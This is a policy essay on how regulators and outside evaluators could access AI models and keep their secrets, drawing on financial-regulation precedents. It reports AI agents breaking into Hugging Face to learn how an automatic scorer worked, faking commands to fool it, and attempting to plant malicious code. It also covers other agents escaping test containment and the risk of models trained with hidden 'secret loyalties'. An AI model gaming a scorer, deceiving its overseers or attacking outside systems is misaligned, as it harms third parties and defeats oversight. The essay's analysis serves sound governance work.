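The case is a limited guide to how courts would treat confidential access. AB 2013 requires much less disclosure than a regulator examining a model would want, so a court might be more sympathetic to a developer facing a demand for weights. But the law requires publication, which confidential access does not, and publication caused the harm in *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court's leading case on trade secrets held by the government. xAI's conduct suggests that it cares about this difference, since it agreed to let CAISI test its models in private two months after losing its motion.

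Some in the industry also find outside audits too burdensome. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act drew complaints about its "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The spending thresholds address much of this concern, since a company that has spent $10 billion on AI can afford an examiner. A stronger objection is that there may not be enough qualified examiners. The bill seems to address this too, because companies would not have to hire a verifier until a year after Commerce had licensed one with capacity to take on clients.

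Developers can also point out that they disclosed the summer's incidents although no federal law required it. Freedman and Hadfield reply that nobody else could have made them do so, and that no independent institution would have discovered the incidents. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, so he has a stake in the argument. He and Hadfield are only partly right about the OpenAI case, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, though OpenAI took several more days to realise that its own agent was responsible. Anthropic's case supports them better, because its break-ins went unnoticed for months. An examiner with access to the company's test logs might have found them sooner.

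European regulators also face the objection that Brussels is regulating American companies. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that a US address does not put a developer beyond the Commission's reach. That is legally sound, since the Act applies to anyone who offers a model in the EU, but the Commission also has to consider the political consequences. Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. A developer with White House support may be able to resist in ways that a trading firm facing the CFTC never could.

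### Whether the government would look for bias in its own favour

*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) criticises CAISI for being too close to the companies it tests. The agency describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government and focuses on national security rather than privacy or the accuracy of information.

Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman worry that the agency is too close to the president. A developer could train a model to favour a particular person or group in ways that are hard to notice, which they call a secret loyalty. The agency would have good reason to look for loyalty to a foreign government or to the developer, but much less reason to look for loyalty to the administration it serves. Officials across the government now use these models to summarise evidence and draft memos, so even a slight bias could affect many decisions.

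The administration can also put pressure on developers through government contracts, export licences for chips and antitrust cases. Dillingham and colleagues add that it might not need to ask, because a company hoping for a contract could act on its own to please the White House.

They give no example of a developer building in such a loyalty, and their evidence of government pressure comes from social media companies. But CAISI's independence is at risk. In 2026 the White House forced out the center's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic. An official who can lose his job that quickly is unlikely to publish a finding that a model flatters the president.

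The FRONTIER Act would only partly solve this problem. Its examiners would work outside the government, but they would need a licence from an official appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. They would look for catastrophic risks, which the bill defines by deaths, injuries and property damage, so they would not usually examine political bias.

Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to create its own technical team, with a legal right to test the models the government uses and a duty to report to Congress. Such a team would have less reason to protect the president, though the president's party sometimes controls Congress. The team would also need more than a customer's access, because a model with a well-hidden loyalty could behave normally in every conversation the team thought to try. It might have to examine the weights and training data to find the loyalty.

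## Inspection without giving the regulator a copy

A regulator can examine code or a model while the owner keeps the only copy. In 2016 Giancarlo suggested that the CFTC examine trading code this way, or read it on computers with no internet connection and return it afterwards.

Reading code at the firm's offices would have largely solved the theft problem, because a hacker who broke into the CFTC would have found no code there. Keeping the code on an offline computer at the agency gives weaker protection. It stops remote hackers, but an employee could still copy files onto a memory stick.

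Most of the other objections would have remained. Owners would still have had no chance to contest a demand before a judge, and inspecting the code on their premises would probably not have answered that objection. The Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule in *Patel* even though the registers stayed at the hotels. Market oversight staff could still have told enforcement colleagues what they had read. A firm that licensed its software from a supplier would have had no code on its premises to show.

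On-site review might have helped with the industry's complaint that CFTC staff would not understand the code. A firm's programmers could have run the code for staff and answered their questions, although staff would then have relied on the people they were examining to explain it.

If the code stays with the firm, an examiner who visits months after a market disruption needs a way to confirm that she is reading the version that ran that day. The firm could send the regulator a hash of each version when it goes into use. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different string. Nobody can reconstruct the code from the hash, but the examiner can compute the hash of the code she is shown and check that it matches the one the regulator received. The same check works on model weights.

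### Review rooms and remote queries

American courts already use secure review for source code in patent cases. Under the model order of the federal court for Northern California, a company puts its code on a computer with no network connection, in a secured room. The other side's experts can read the code there and request printouts of limited portions, but they may not copy it onto any device.

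Charnock and colleagues list similar practices that AI developers could borrow from other industries, such as escorts for visitors, background checks and accounts that switch off automatically. These protect the files well, but examiners will still remember some of what they saw, and an evaluator who reviews several AI companies might carry know-how from one to another without meaning to. The company can also see which files an examiner opens, and may guess from them what she suspects.

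A review room works better for documents and training data than for weights, because an examiner has to run weights rather than read them. She can do that from her own office if the developer sets up grey-box access. The developer's servers run the model and return internal values, such as the probabilities of possible next words, while the weights stay on those servers.

The returned values still reveal something about the weights. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used such probabilities to work out a commercial model's size and recover one of its layers. A developer can make this harder by capping the number of queries, but a thorough evaluation may need many.

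Remote access also requires the examiner to trust the developer. She can't easily tell whether the servers are running the model she asked for, and the developer can read her questions unless it turns off its logs.

### Tests on secure hardware

Secure hardware can hide the questions from the developer as well as the weights from the examiner. It uses an enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose contents stay encrypted even to the people who run the machine. In outline, a test works like this:

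1. The developer and the evaluator show each other the code they want to run, blacking out agreed parts that would give away secrets. Each approves the other's code.
2. The enclave loads the code, and the chip produces a signed statement of exactly what it has loaded. Engineers call this attestation.
3. Each side compares the statement with the code it approved. If they match, the developer releases the key to its encrypted weights and the evaluator releases the key to its encrypted questions.
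4. The model answers the questions inside the enclave, which encrypts the answers so that only the evaluator can read them.

Google announced a trial of this method in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first of its kind on a proprietary frontier-class model. Two organisations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, used unreleased questions from the benchmark group MLCommons, while Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. OpenMined, whose software coordinated the tests, explains in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google could see neither the questions nor the answers.

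An enclave could ease a problem in the European rules, which let the Commission make a developer switch off its logs to keep test questions secret. The developer could still record who connected and how much data left its systems, because it would be unable to read the questions.

But the trial ran on Google's own cloud, and MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that Google remained part of the chain of trust. A regulator would probably want someone other than the developer to run the machines. It would also need to know that the weights in the enclave were the ones customers use, which code attestation alone does not establish.

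The method works best for tests that the evaluator has fixed in advance. If an answer looks odd, she cannot start examining the model's internals until the developer approves any new code she needs. Someone investigating an accident would constantly need such approvals. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves require everyone to be online at the same time and need to become more efficient at very large computations.

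### Which kinds of access are most dangerous

A model can leak once its developer gives copies to others. In 2023 Meta sent the weights of its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

Hurel and colleagues recount this case in a framework that matches each kind of access with its risks. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published it in May 2026 after three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts. The framework has seven risk categories:

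- theft of the model
- reconstruction of the model from knowledge of how the developer built it
- tampering
- jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety training
- accidental exposure
- stolen log-in details
- access that stays open after the evaluation ends.

It treats harmful use of the model as a possible outcome of these. The summary lists six types of access and the main text lists seven, while the matrix has eight rows because it separates training data from test results.

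| What the evaluator can reach | Risks that Hurel and colleagues rate as high |
|---|---|
| The model's answers and some values behind them | Jailbreaks |
| Weights and internals, to read | Theft, accidental exposure |
| Weights and internals, to change | Tampering, jailbreaks, harmful use, lingering access |
| Settings and standing instructions | None |
| Training data | Reconstruction, accidental exposure |
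| Results of the developer's own tests | Accidental exposure |
| Connected tools and outside systems | Lingering access |
| The computers that run the model | Stolen log-ins, lingering access |

Many of the recommended controls are ordinary computer security measures. Accounts should expire automatically, evaluators should use hardware keys to log in, and sensitive work should take place in systems that block exports. Contracts should require evaluators to destroy data and report breaches. Developers are responsible for the technical controls and share responsibility for most of the others with evaluators.

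Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative, and most of the examples behind them come from settings other than third-party evaluation. Google supported the project, which is some reason for caution because a developer benefits from strict rules for evaluators. Still, they argue for making outside access workable rather than restricting it.

A bigger limitation is that the framework excludes access by regulators. Several of its controls depend on contracts that an agency may be unable to sign. A developer can require a private evaluator to destroy its notes, but the CFTC could not have agreed to do so if federal records law required it to keep them.

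In their January 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues argue that developers can manage these risks, and suggest giving evaluators deeper access as a model's capabilities increase. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in ability might call for grey-box access. They would consider white-box access when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation results.

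They also count time as part of access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. An evaluator who gets the weights for only a few days may spend that time building the tools to study them.

### Resident bank examiners

In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Reserve have long stationed teams of examiners at the largest banks. These examiners can read internal risk reports as managers receive them and sit in on meetings. They can also question staff and follow up on vague answers without waiting for the next formal inspection.

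The law encourages banks to be open with examiners. A bank that gives its supervisor privileged legal advice can still claim the privilege against anyone else. An examiner who reveals the names of a bank's borrowers without permission commits a federal crime. The bank also generally may not publish its own examination report or rating, because the agency owns them.

Secrecy makes banks more candid and reduces the risk that a poor rating will start a run on deposits. It also makes it hard for outsiders to judge the examiners. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors. The public learned this only when the Federal Reserve published a review of the failure the following month.

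Examiners who spend years at one bank may also come to see things as its managers do. In 2009 David Beim, a Columbia University professor, wrote in a confidential report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that its staff deferred too much to banks. Five years later Carmen Segarra, whom the New York Fed had stationed at Goldman Sachs and then dismissed, released secret recordings in which colleagues seemed reluctant to challenge the bank. The New York Fed rejected her allegations. Agencies rotate examiners to try to limit the problem, and senior examiners must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they recently supervised.

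Even a large resident team can miss a problem if the bank keeps it out of the reports the team reads. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades by its London office, although the OCC had dozens of examiners at the bank. A Senate investigation found that JPMorgan had left data about the portfolio out of its regular reports to the agency.

Bank examiners are government employees with a legal right to examine the bank's affairs, but the examiners in the best-documented case of on-site access at an AI company were there at the company's invitation.

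### Six days at OpenAI

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers into its offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a research group that tests AI models. Ryan Greenblatt, of the safety group Redwood Research, worked with them under a contract with METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the three spent six days there over three visits. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth about $400,000.

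On 29 July, the two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and had OpenAI meant them for testing or for wider use?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. How did they work together?
7. Did the test that OpenAI had set them contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last one. The agreement ruled out every other question, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had penetrated the systems they attacked, and whether the company's own investigation and repairs were adequate. The investigators also could not examine how training had produced the behaviour. METR had wanted investigations to explain this, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

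The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal prototype that the company never meant to release. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution after such an attack, but it prevented anyone from testing an explanation by putting the model back in the same situation.

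They had no direct access to OpenAI's data systems either, so they had to request data from the company. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, which it had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. The original plan allowed two days on site, but the investigators pointed out gaps in the data and OpenAI invited them back twice. For the last visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts covering agents that had used the main message board.

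To check how complete their evidence was, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Examiners who depend on a company for evidence should do this kind of check whenever they can. It was possible here because OpenAI had also handed over the contents of the message board. The company could have ended the investigation after the first visit.

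The access produced a better account of the attack. OpenAI had first reported that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to a test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the codes that counted as correct answers. But they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they got the codes as well, so they looked for ways to fool it. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands that agents had deliberately faked, though only in small experiments.

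Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, too much for the investigators to read in full, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. One agent described an attempt to plant malicious code at Hugging Face without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators noticed no outright lies, but were not confident that they would have caught them. A regulator with its own copy of the transcripts could have checked the work with another company's model, or given its staff months to read.

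OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, but the investigators kept the right to describe in general the scope and terms of their work. The company limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in their private report, and they paraphrased others. They said OpenAI had made no other cuts important to their conclusions, except those the report noted.

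They also admitted that, while editing, they worried a harsh process might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They stood by their conclusions, but investigators who need a company's goodwill for their next investigation are in a weak position to argue with it over the wording of a report.

The 91-page report appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's account drew on the investigators' findings, but they had not seen it and could not vouch for it. The investigators praised OpenAI's staff as forthcoming and called the exercise an excellent precedent. It is a good precedent for cooperation, but a company with more to hide could offer the same seven questions and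 stop after two days.

### Evaluators who stay

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company with continuing access to its systems and staff, much as a resident examiner does at a bank. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly. He also said that Anthropic was giving outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*).

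Amodei's reason was that, although Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An evaluator inside the company can ask about something that no report mentions. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) included evaluators inside AI companies among its proposals for legislation. Legislation would matter a good deal, because a company can withdraw a voluntary invitation.

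Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, wants the US government to send private evaluators into AI companies and give them a direct line to officials. The evaluators would read internal messages and logs, and talk to executives. He argues that many of the worst risks come from decisions about how to train a model, made long before there is a product to test. If Congress does not act, he would have the White House ask the companies to agree, since they are unlikely to refuse. He concedes that this is an objectionable way to govern. Such an agreement would also leave the evaluators' access dependent on whoever is in the White House.

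Leicht prefers private evaluators to officials partly because the government lacks the experts, and partly because he thinks government staff inside private companies would be too intrusive. He also thinks AI researchers would talk more freely to people they know. That familiarity could also make evaluators reluctant to criticise the companies they inspect. He suggests rotating evaluators, as bank supervisors do, and expects them to become more confrontational once the government requires their presence. Rotation will be difficult while so few organisations can do the work. He says METR comes closest to being able to do it, and Apollo Research is still catching up.

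Goyal and colleagues describe the alternative, a large body of outside auditors with less access but more independence. The two groups could work together, with auditors who don't work on site or have friends at the company checking some of the embedded evaluators' conclusions.

### Who may read and publish the findings

An evaluator may see everything and still be unable to make its findings public. AVERI, for example, gave Google its results from the secure-hardware trial in confidence, and MINT Research notes that no safety score for the model was published.

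Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a more open arrangement in June 2026, before Amodei's essays. Every frontier developer would engage at least one independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the evaluator could have no financial ties to the developer. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. Assignment would also ease the pressure that Wijk and colleagues described, because an evaluator who annoyed one company would not lose the next job.

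Others want the company to have no control over the text. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and asked for the kind of access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes. Airlines and manufacturers help the board establish the facts, but the board writes the conclusions and decides what to publish.

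Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some information. A full account of how agents escaped from a test could help someone repeat the attack, and details of a model's training could help a rival. These reasons justify removing particular passages, but the company shouldn't decide alone which ones. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from a network of government AI institutes, recommends that evaluators give readers enough information to understand and trust their results. Evaluators can't promise to do this if the company makes the final decision about what to remove.

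A fairer rule would let the company propose and explain cuts to the published report, and a government office or another outsider would settle disagreements. Officials would get the complete version, as they would under the FRONTIER Act. The published version would say what kind of information was missing and whether it affected the conclusions, which Wijk and colleagues managed to do even under OpenAI's terms. Bank supervisors keep much more secret, but they have to worry that bad news could itself make a bank fail. An AI developer might lose customers after a critical report on its model, which is a much weaker reason for withholding information from the public.

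## Whether regulators can keep secrets

In November 2016 Giancarlo wrote that it was "absurd" to expect the CFTC to keep source code secure without specific protections in the rule. He cited hackers' theft of 21.5 million records from the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's human resources agency. He also cited an attack that had just crashed the CFTC's own servers by flooding them with traffic, but this example is less relevant because flooding a server doesn't give attackers its data.

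Financial regulators have held very little trading code, so the best available evidence of how well they would protect it is how they have handled other valuable secrets.

### Break-ins from outside

Companies file their financial reports with the SEC through a system called EDGAR. They can send a test filing first to check that the system will accept the real one. The tests did not require true figures, but some companies included actual earnings they had not yet published.

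In 2016 hackers got past the log-in controls on EDGAR, the SEC's filing system, and copied thousands of test filings. The SEC (2019) alleged that traders made at least $4.1 million by trading on the stolen earnings figures before at least 157 announcements between May and October.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Ukrainian Nationals Indicted in Computer Hacking and Securities Fraud Scheme* shows how quickly the hackers worked in one case. On 19 May 2016 a company uploaded a test filing at 3:32 p.m., and the hackers took it six minutes later. Between 3:42 and 3:59 a trader bought about $2.4 million of the company's shares. At 4:02 the company announced that it expected record earnings. The trader sold the shares over the next day for a profit of more than $270,000.

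The SEC detected an intrusion in 2016 but learned only in August 2017 that it might have led to illegal trading, according to a statement by its chairman, Jay Clayton, quoted by MeriTalk. The agency disclosed the intrusion the next month. Clayton's *Statement on EDGAR Hacking Enforcement Action* (2019) described a review of EDGAR and the SEC's other computer systems. Three of those accused in the hacking case settled in November 2020, according to the SEC's *Three Traders Settle Fraud Charges in Edgar Hacking Case* (2020).

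One of the accused hackers also faced charges over an earlier scheme, in which thieves took unpublished press releases from three private newswires. The SEC put the profits from that scheme at more than $100 million. Private companies had therefore protected the same kind of secret no better than the government had.

The most serious known break-in at an American bank regulator lasted much longer. On 11 February 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) learned of unusual activity between an administrator's account and staff mailboxes, and it disabled the account the next day. Bloomberg reported that the intruders had been able to read more than 150,000 emails, going back to mid-2023, from about 100 officials' accounts. In April the OCC told Congress that the emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. Its acting head, Rodney Hood, blamed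 long-standing weaknesses in how the agency was organised.

No one has publicly shown that the intruders used the information, but the breach harmed the OCC's work because JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon reduced the information they sent the agency electronically. Even when a regulator has a legal right to information, getting it can become slower and harder once companies stop trusting the regulator's computers.

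In October 2025, during a government shutdown, a man stole four laptops from an SEC regional office after a security guard let him through a locked door, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Suspect arrested for SEC regional office burglary during lapse in appropriations* (2026). SEC policy had required encryption on laptops since 2010, so the thief probably could not read their contents.

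### Misuse and carelessness by staff

Giancarlo also cited a breach at the OCC. In November 2015, shortly before retiring, an employee copied more than 10,000 records onto two thumb drives without permission. The agency discovered this the following September, when it reviewed old downloads. It asked for the drives back, but he could not find them. The files were encrypted, and the OCC reported no sign that anyone had misused them. By then it had begun requiring a supervisor's approval before staff could copy files onto removable drives.

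InvestmentNews' *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (2026) describes a case reported in July 2026 by the SEC's inspector general, who investigates misconduct at the agency. An employee, since retired, opened the enforcement division's case system at home without a work reason and left the room while her adult son read about an active investigation. She later said she had wanted to show him that the agency was working on the matter.

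In May 2025 a screenshot appeared on X. The son also sent images privately, including one that showed the contact details of an SEC employee on the case. The inspector general referred the matter to federal prosecutors, who declined to charge either of them. The disclosure could have warned the people under investigation, but there is no public evidence that it damaged the case.

Other SEC staff have moved secrets to less secure places for their own convenience. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General, an enforcement lawyer sent more than 500 emails containing nonpublic information to and from his personal account over four years, and some of the emails identified whistleblowers. The SEC Office of Inspector General (2026) found that another lawyer, who later resigned, secretly recorded an interview with a whistleblower and used an unapproved AI service to transcribe it.

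A case from around 2010 more closely resembles an inspection of trading code. A small SEC team inspected the computer networks of stock exchanges, so its laptops could hold information that would help someone attack those networks. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Into Misuse of Resources and Violations of Information Technology Security Policies* (2012) describes how staff took laptops without encryption or virus protection on inspections and left them unattended in hotel rooms. Nobody reported a laptop lost or stolen, but investigators warned that any of the unprotected ones could have been compromised. Two of the staff resigned.

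These failures happened despite training. The SEC was spending an average of $20,000 a year per person on training the inspection team. The lawyer who emailed himself had taken more than a dozen courses on handling information, and supervisors had spoken to him at least five times. Software that blocks unauthorised copying would probably have helped more than another course.

### Disclosure on purpose or by mistake

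Some leaks come from people who think the public should have the information. In August 2011 Senator Bernie Sanders gave the *Wall Street Journal* confidential CFTC records identifying traders with large positions in oil in the summer of 2008, when prices reached a record. He argued that Americans had a right to know who had been speculating. The positions were three years old, so a rival could have done little with them, but a firm whose trading code leaked could have lost much more.

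Better computer security would not have stopped Sanders, because the CFTC may give confidential information to congressional committees and cannot control what happens to it once another branch of government has it. Giancarlo also wrote that the CFTC's special calls, its demands for information during routine market oversight, had led to inadvertent disclosures, though he gave no examples.

A dispute over academic research was less clear-cut. The CFTC had brought in outside economists to study its transaction records. In late 2012 a draft paper using those records estimated how much high-frequency traders earned from trading a share-index future. CME Group, which runs the exchange where that future trades, complained that such papers might violate the law protecting traders' confidential information. The CFTC suspended the research programme, and its inspector general later investigated.

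The paper reported results for groups of traders and did not name firms. No firm publicly showed that a rival had learned its strategy from the research, but CME had reason to worry. When only a few firms dominate a market, an average for a small group can reveal a lot about its largest member. The agency could have checked papers for this risk before publication. Suspending the research also stopped work that gave the public useful information about automated trading.

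Of these incidents, only the EDGAR intrusion caused a financial loss that anyone has measured. This is partly because the thieves took figures that would become public within hours, so they had to trade quickly, and investigators could spot the pattern in their trades. A thief who studied stolen trading code could use it quietly for months.

### The audit trail has no known breach

No breach of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), the database of US stock and options orders, has become public. The American Securities Association (ASA), one of the CAT's most persistent critics, would have had every reason to cite one. Its July 2026 statement, *SEC Inspector General Report on Former Employee Data Breach Validates ASA's Warnings*, instead relied on the incident in which an employee showed her son a case file from a separate SEC system.

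This record is reassuring, but the SEC could have missed a leak by its own staff. An audit by its inspector general, covering January 2023 to August 2024, found an "elevated" risk of leakage, according to a Reuters report by Gillison. During that time, officials could not monitor or block emails containing CAT data, and more than 200 SEC employees had access to the database. The SEC accepted the auditors' recommendations and said it had since adopted stronger controls.

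A broader review, the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Year 2025 Independent Evaluation* (2026), rated the agency's information security at level 3 out of 5, one level below what federal evaluators count as "effective". Outside testers, however, found no way into the SEC's systems from the internet.

The testers also sent fake emails to 993 employees to see whether they would give up their passwords. The SEC's filter stopped the emails at first, so the agency let them through to continue the test. Nine employees then typed in their passwords. A real attacker could get started with one password, though most systems that hold sensitive data also require a second proof of identity.

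The SEC's own defences will matter more if its plan to take over the database from FINRA's subsidiary goes ahead.

### What removing personal data achieved

The SEC reduced the possible harm from a breach of the CAT by removing personal information from it. In 2020 it let the exchanges and FINRA leave out social security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it did the same for the names, addresses and birth years of US individuals. In a January 2026 order, it made both changes part of the CAT's rules and extended them to companies, foreign customers and people authorised to trade for others. It also let the exchanges and FINRA delete the personal data already collected.

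Critics feared identity theft and objected to the government keeping records on millions of people it did not suspect of anything. Some argued that this violated the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches. FINRA helps run the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), and its chief executive, Robert Cook, also called in January 2025 for the database to stop collecting personal information on retail investors.

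Regulators can still use a code to follow one customer across brokers, but they can no longer look up the person's name immediately. They have to ask brokers for it, often through the older "blue sheets" system, which gives firms ten business days to reply. That delay could matter if a suspect is moving money abroad.

The change also sends more personal data through blue sheets. A commenter told the SEC that one reply could contain tens or hundreds of thousands of unencrypted social security numbers. Someone who intercepted it would still get far fewer names than the CAT once held, but the SEC should not assume this data is safe just because it is no longer in the main database.

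Removing personal data gave professional trading firms much less protection. The CAT still contains all their orders, including cancelled ones. Many of the largest firms are registered brokers, so the records identify them directly. A competitor with several months of this data could study how a firm changed its orders when prices moved, and might work out part of its strategy.

Data can also leak after a regulator downloads it. The SEC proposed in August 2020 to ban bulk downloads and make users analyse the data in secure workspaces. It had not adopted the proposal by April 2026, when it asked the public whether it needed new rules on storing and tracking downloaded data. A ban would slow some research, but it would keep copies off the computers of more than two dozen exchanges.

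### The industry's warning about AI-assisted hacking

In April 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of large banks to discuss the hacking threat from Anthropic's Mythos model. Days later the American Securities Association wrote to Bessent that the CAT was exposed to the same threat. Its letter, *Immediate Action Required* (2026), notes that Mythos had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and quotes an Anthropic researcher's warning that similar abilities could be widely available within six to twelve months.

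The association represents regional financial firms, and brokers pay most of the CAT's costs. The association had opposed the database for years before Mythos existed. In its letter, it described the CAT as holding the names and addresses of every retail customer, although the SEC had allowed the operators to delete them three months earlier. It acknowledged later in the letter that this part of the database might change, but argued that the customer code was itself personal information.

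Its general warning still holds. An attacker who needed a large team of experts in 2016 may now need only a few people and a capable model. The SEC's good penetration test result is also less reassuring now, because the evaluation covered a period before Anthropic announced Mythos.

But the letter identifies no particular flaw in the CAT, and defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own systems. The association wants brokers to keep personal data and send it only when a regulator asks. This would prevent a thief from getting everything in one break-in, but it would also leave the data in many systems, some run by small firms with less money for security than the CAT has.

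### How model weights differ

Model weights face somewhat different threats, partly because the files are so large. A trading system with a million lines of code might take up 40 megabytes, small enough to send in a few emails. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief would need about 22 hours to copy it over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, and a security team could notice such a large transfer.

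A lawyer who forwards documents to his personal email is therefore unlikely to leak a frontier model by accident, and no one can memorise its weights the way an examiner might remember a trading rule. But a terabyte fits on a cheap, pocket-sized drive, and an agency that had lost track of two thumb drives could lose that drive too.

Training details are easier to leak than model weights. A screenshot could show how a company had solved an important problem, and an employee could describe the solution to a friend. A regulator that asked for documents instead of weights would avoid the worst kind of theft, but careless staff could do more damage than they could with weights.

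Weights also attract stronger attackers. The EDGAR hackers wanted a quick profit, while a foreign government might spend years trying to steal a leading model's weights. In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, published a scale of five security levels for protecting weights, each meant to stop a certain kind of attacker.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Resources of a typical attack |
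|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Most operations by the leading state hacking organisations | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Those organisations' highest-priority operations | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

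These levels measure something different from the federal ratings, so the SEC's level 3 federal rating does not mean that it could stop a criminal group. The EDGAR hackers appear to have been a fairly small criminal group, and the SEC evidently could not stop them in 2016.

At the lower levels, a company needs sound ordinary security, such as prompt software updates and strong log-in checks. Level 3 requires much stricter limits on who can reach the weights and how data can leave. At level 5, the company would keep weights on isolated computers, protected about as well as a government's most important secrets. Nevo and colleagues thought this would take years and require help from national security agencies. They also advised developers to keep weights on a few closely monitored systems, and giving a regulator its own copy would go against that advice.

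AI-assisted hacking makes the table's last column outdated. If a model can do the work of several experts, a criminal group might mount an attack that once needed a state's resources. A holder would then need stronger security to stay at the same level.

### Security at the government bodies that test AI

There is little public information about how the main government testers would protect a model. CAISI, the American tester, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which wrote some of the security standards that the CAT must follow. That suggests CAISI has access to good advice, but not that it meets those standards itself. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and can call on the country's National Cyber Security Centre.

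The European Commission's AI Office has the clearest legal duty to keep secrets. Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to take "adequate and effective" cybersecurity measures to protect the information they obtain, but it does not define "adequate". Security that is adequate for company documents might be far too weak for model weights, which the Commission can now demand.

None of the three has publicly said which RAND level its computers would reach. There is also no public evidence that any of them holds the weights of a proprietary frontier model, so they may never have needed the highest levels. They can do much of their testing on a model that runs on its developer's servers. Before a government agency took a copy of a model's weights, it would be reasonable for someone outside both the agency and the developer to test the agency's defences, as outside testers did at the SEC.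 The testers could publish the level they thought the agency had reached while keeping the details secret.

### Developers leak too

A regulator can be as secure as the companies it oversees without being perfectly secure. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI trade secrets. He had uploaded files about its AI computing systems to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese companies. His method resembled the SEC lawyer's, although his motive was much worse.

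In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published about half a million lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, in a routine software release. Copies spread before the company could withdraw it. The next month Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Mythos through a contractor's systems. The access involved using the model, not copying it, but Anthropic had restricted Mythos because it was dangerous if misused.

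OpenAI and Anthropic also failed to contain their agents during tests that year. Those failures are relevant because an agent that can reach the internet without permission might one day be able to send model weights there.

None of these incidents is known to have exposed a frontier model's weights, but they show that developers have some of the same problems as regulators, including dishonest staff, simple mistakes and contractors with weaker controls. A developer that opposed government access on security grounds would need to explain why the agency was likely to keep secrets less well than the developer.

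Giving a regulator a copy of a developer's model would increase the risk of theft even if the regulator's security matched the developer's, because a thief could target either copy.

### The added risk from one more holder

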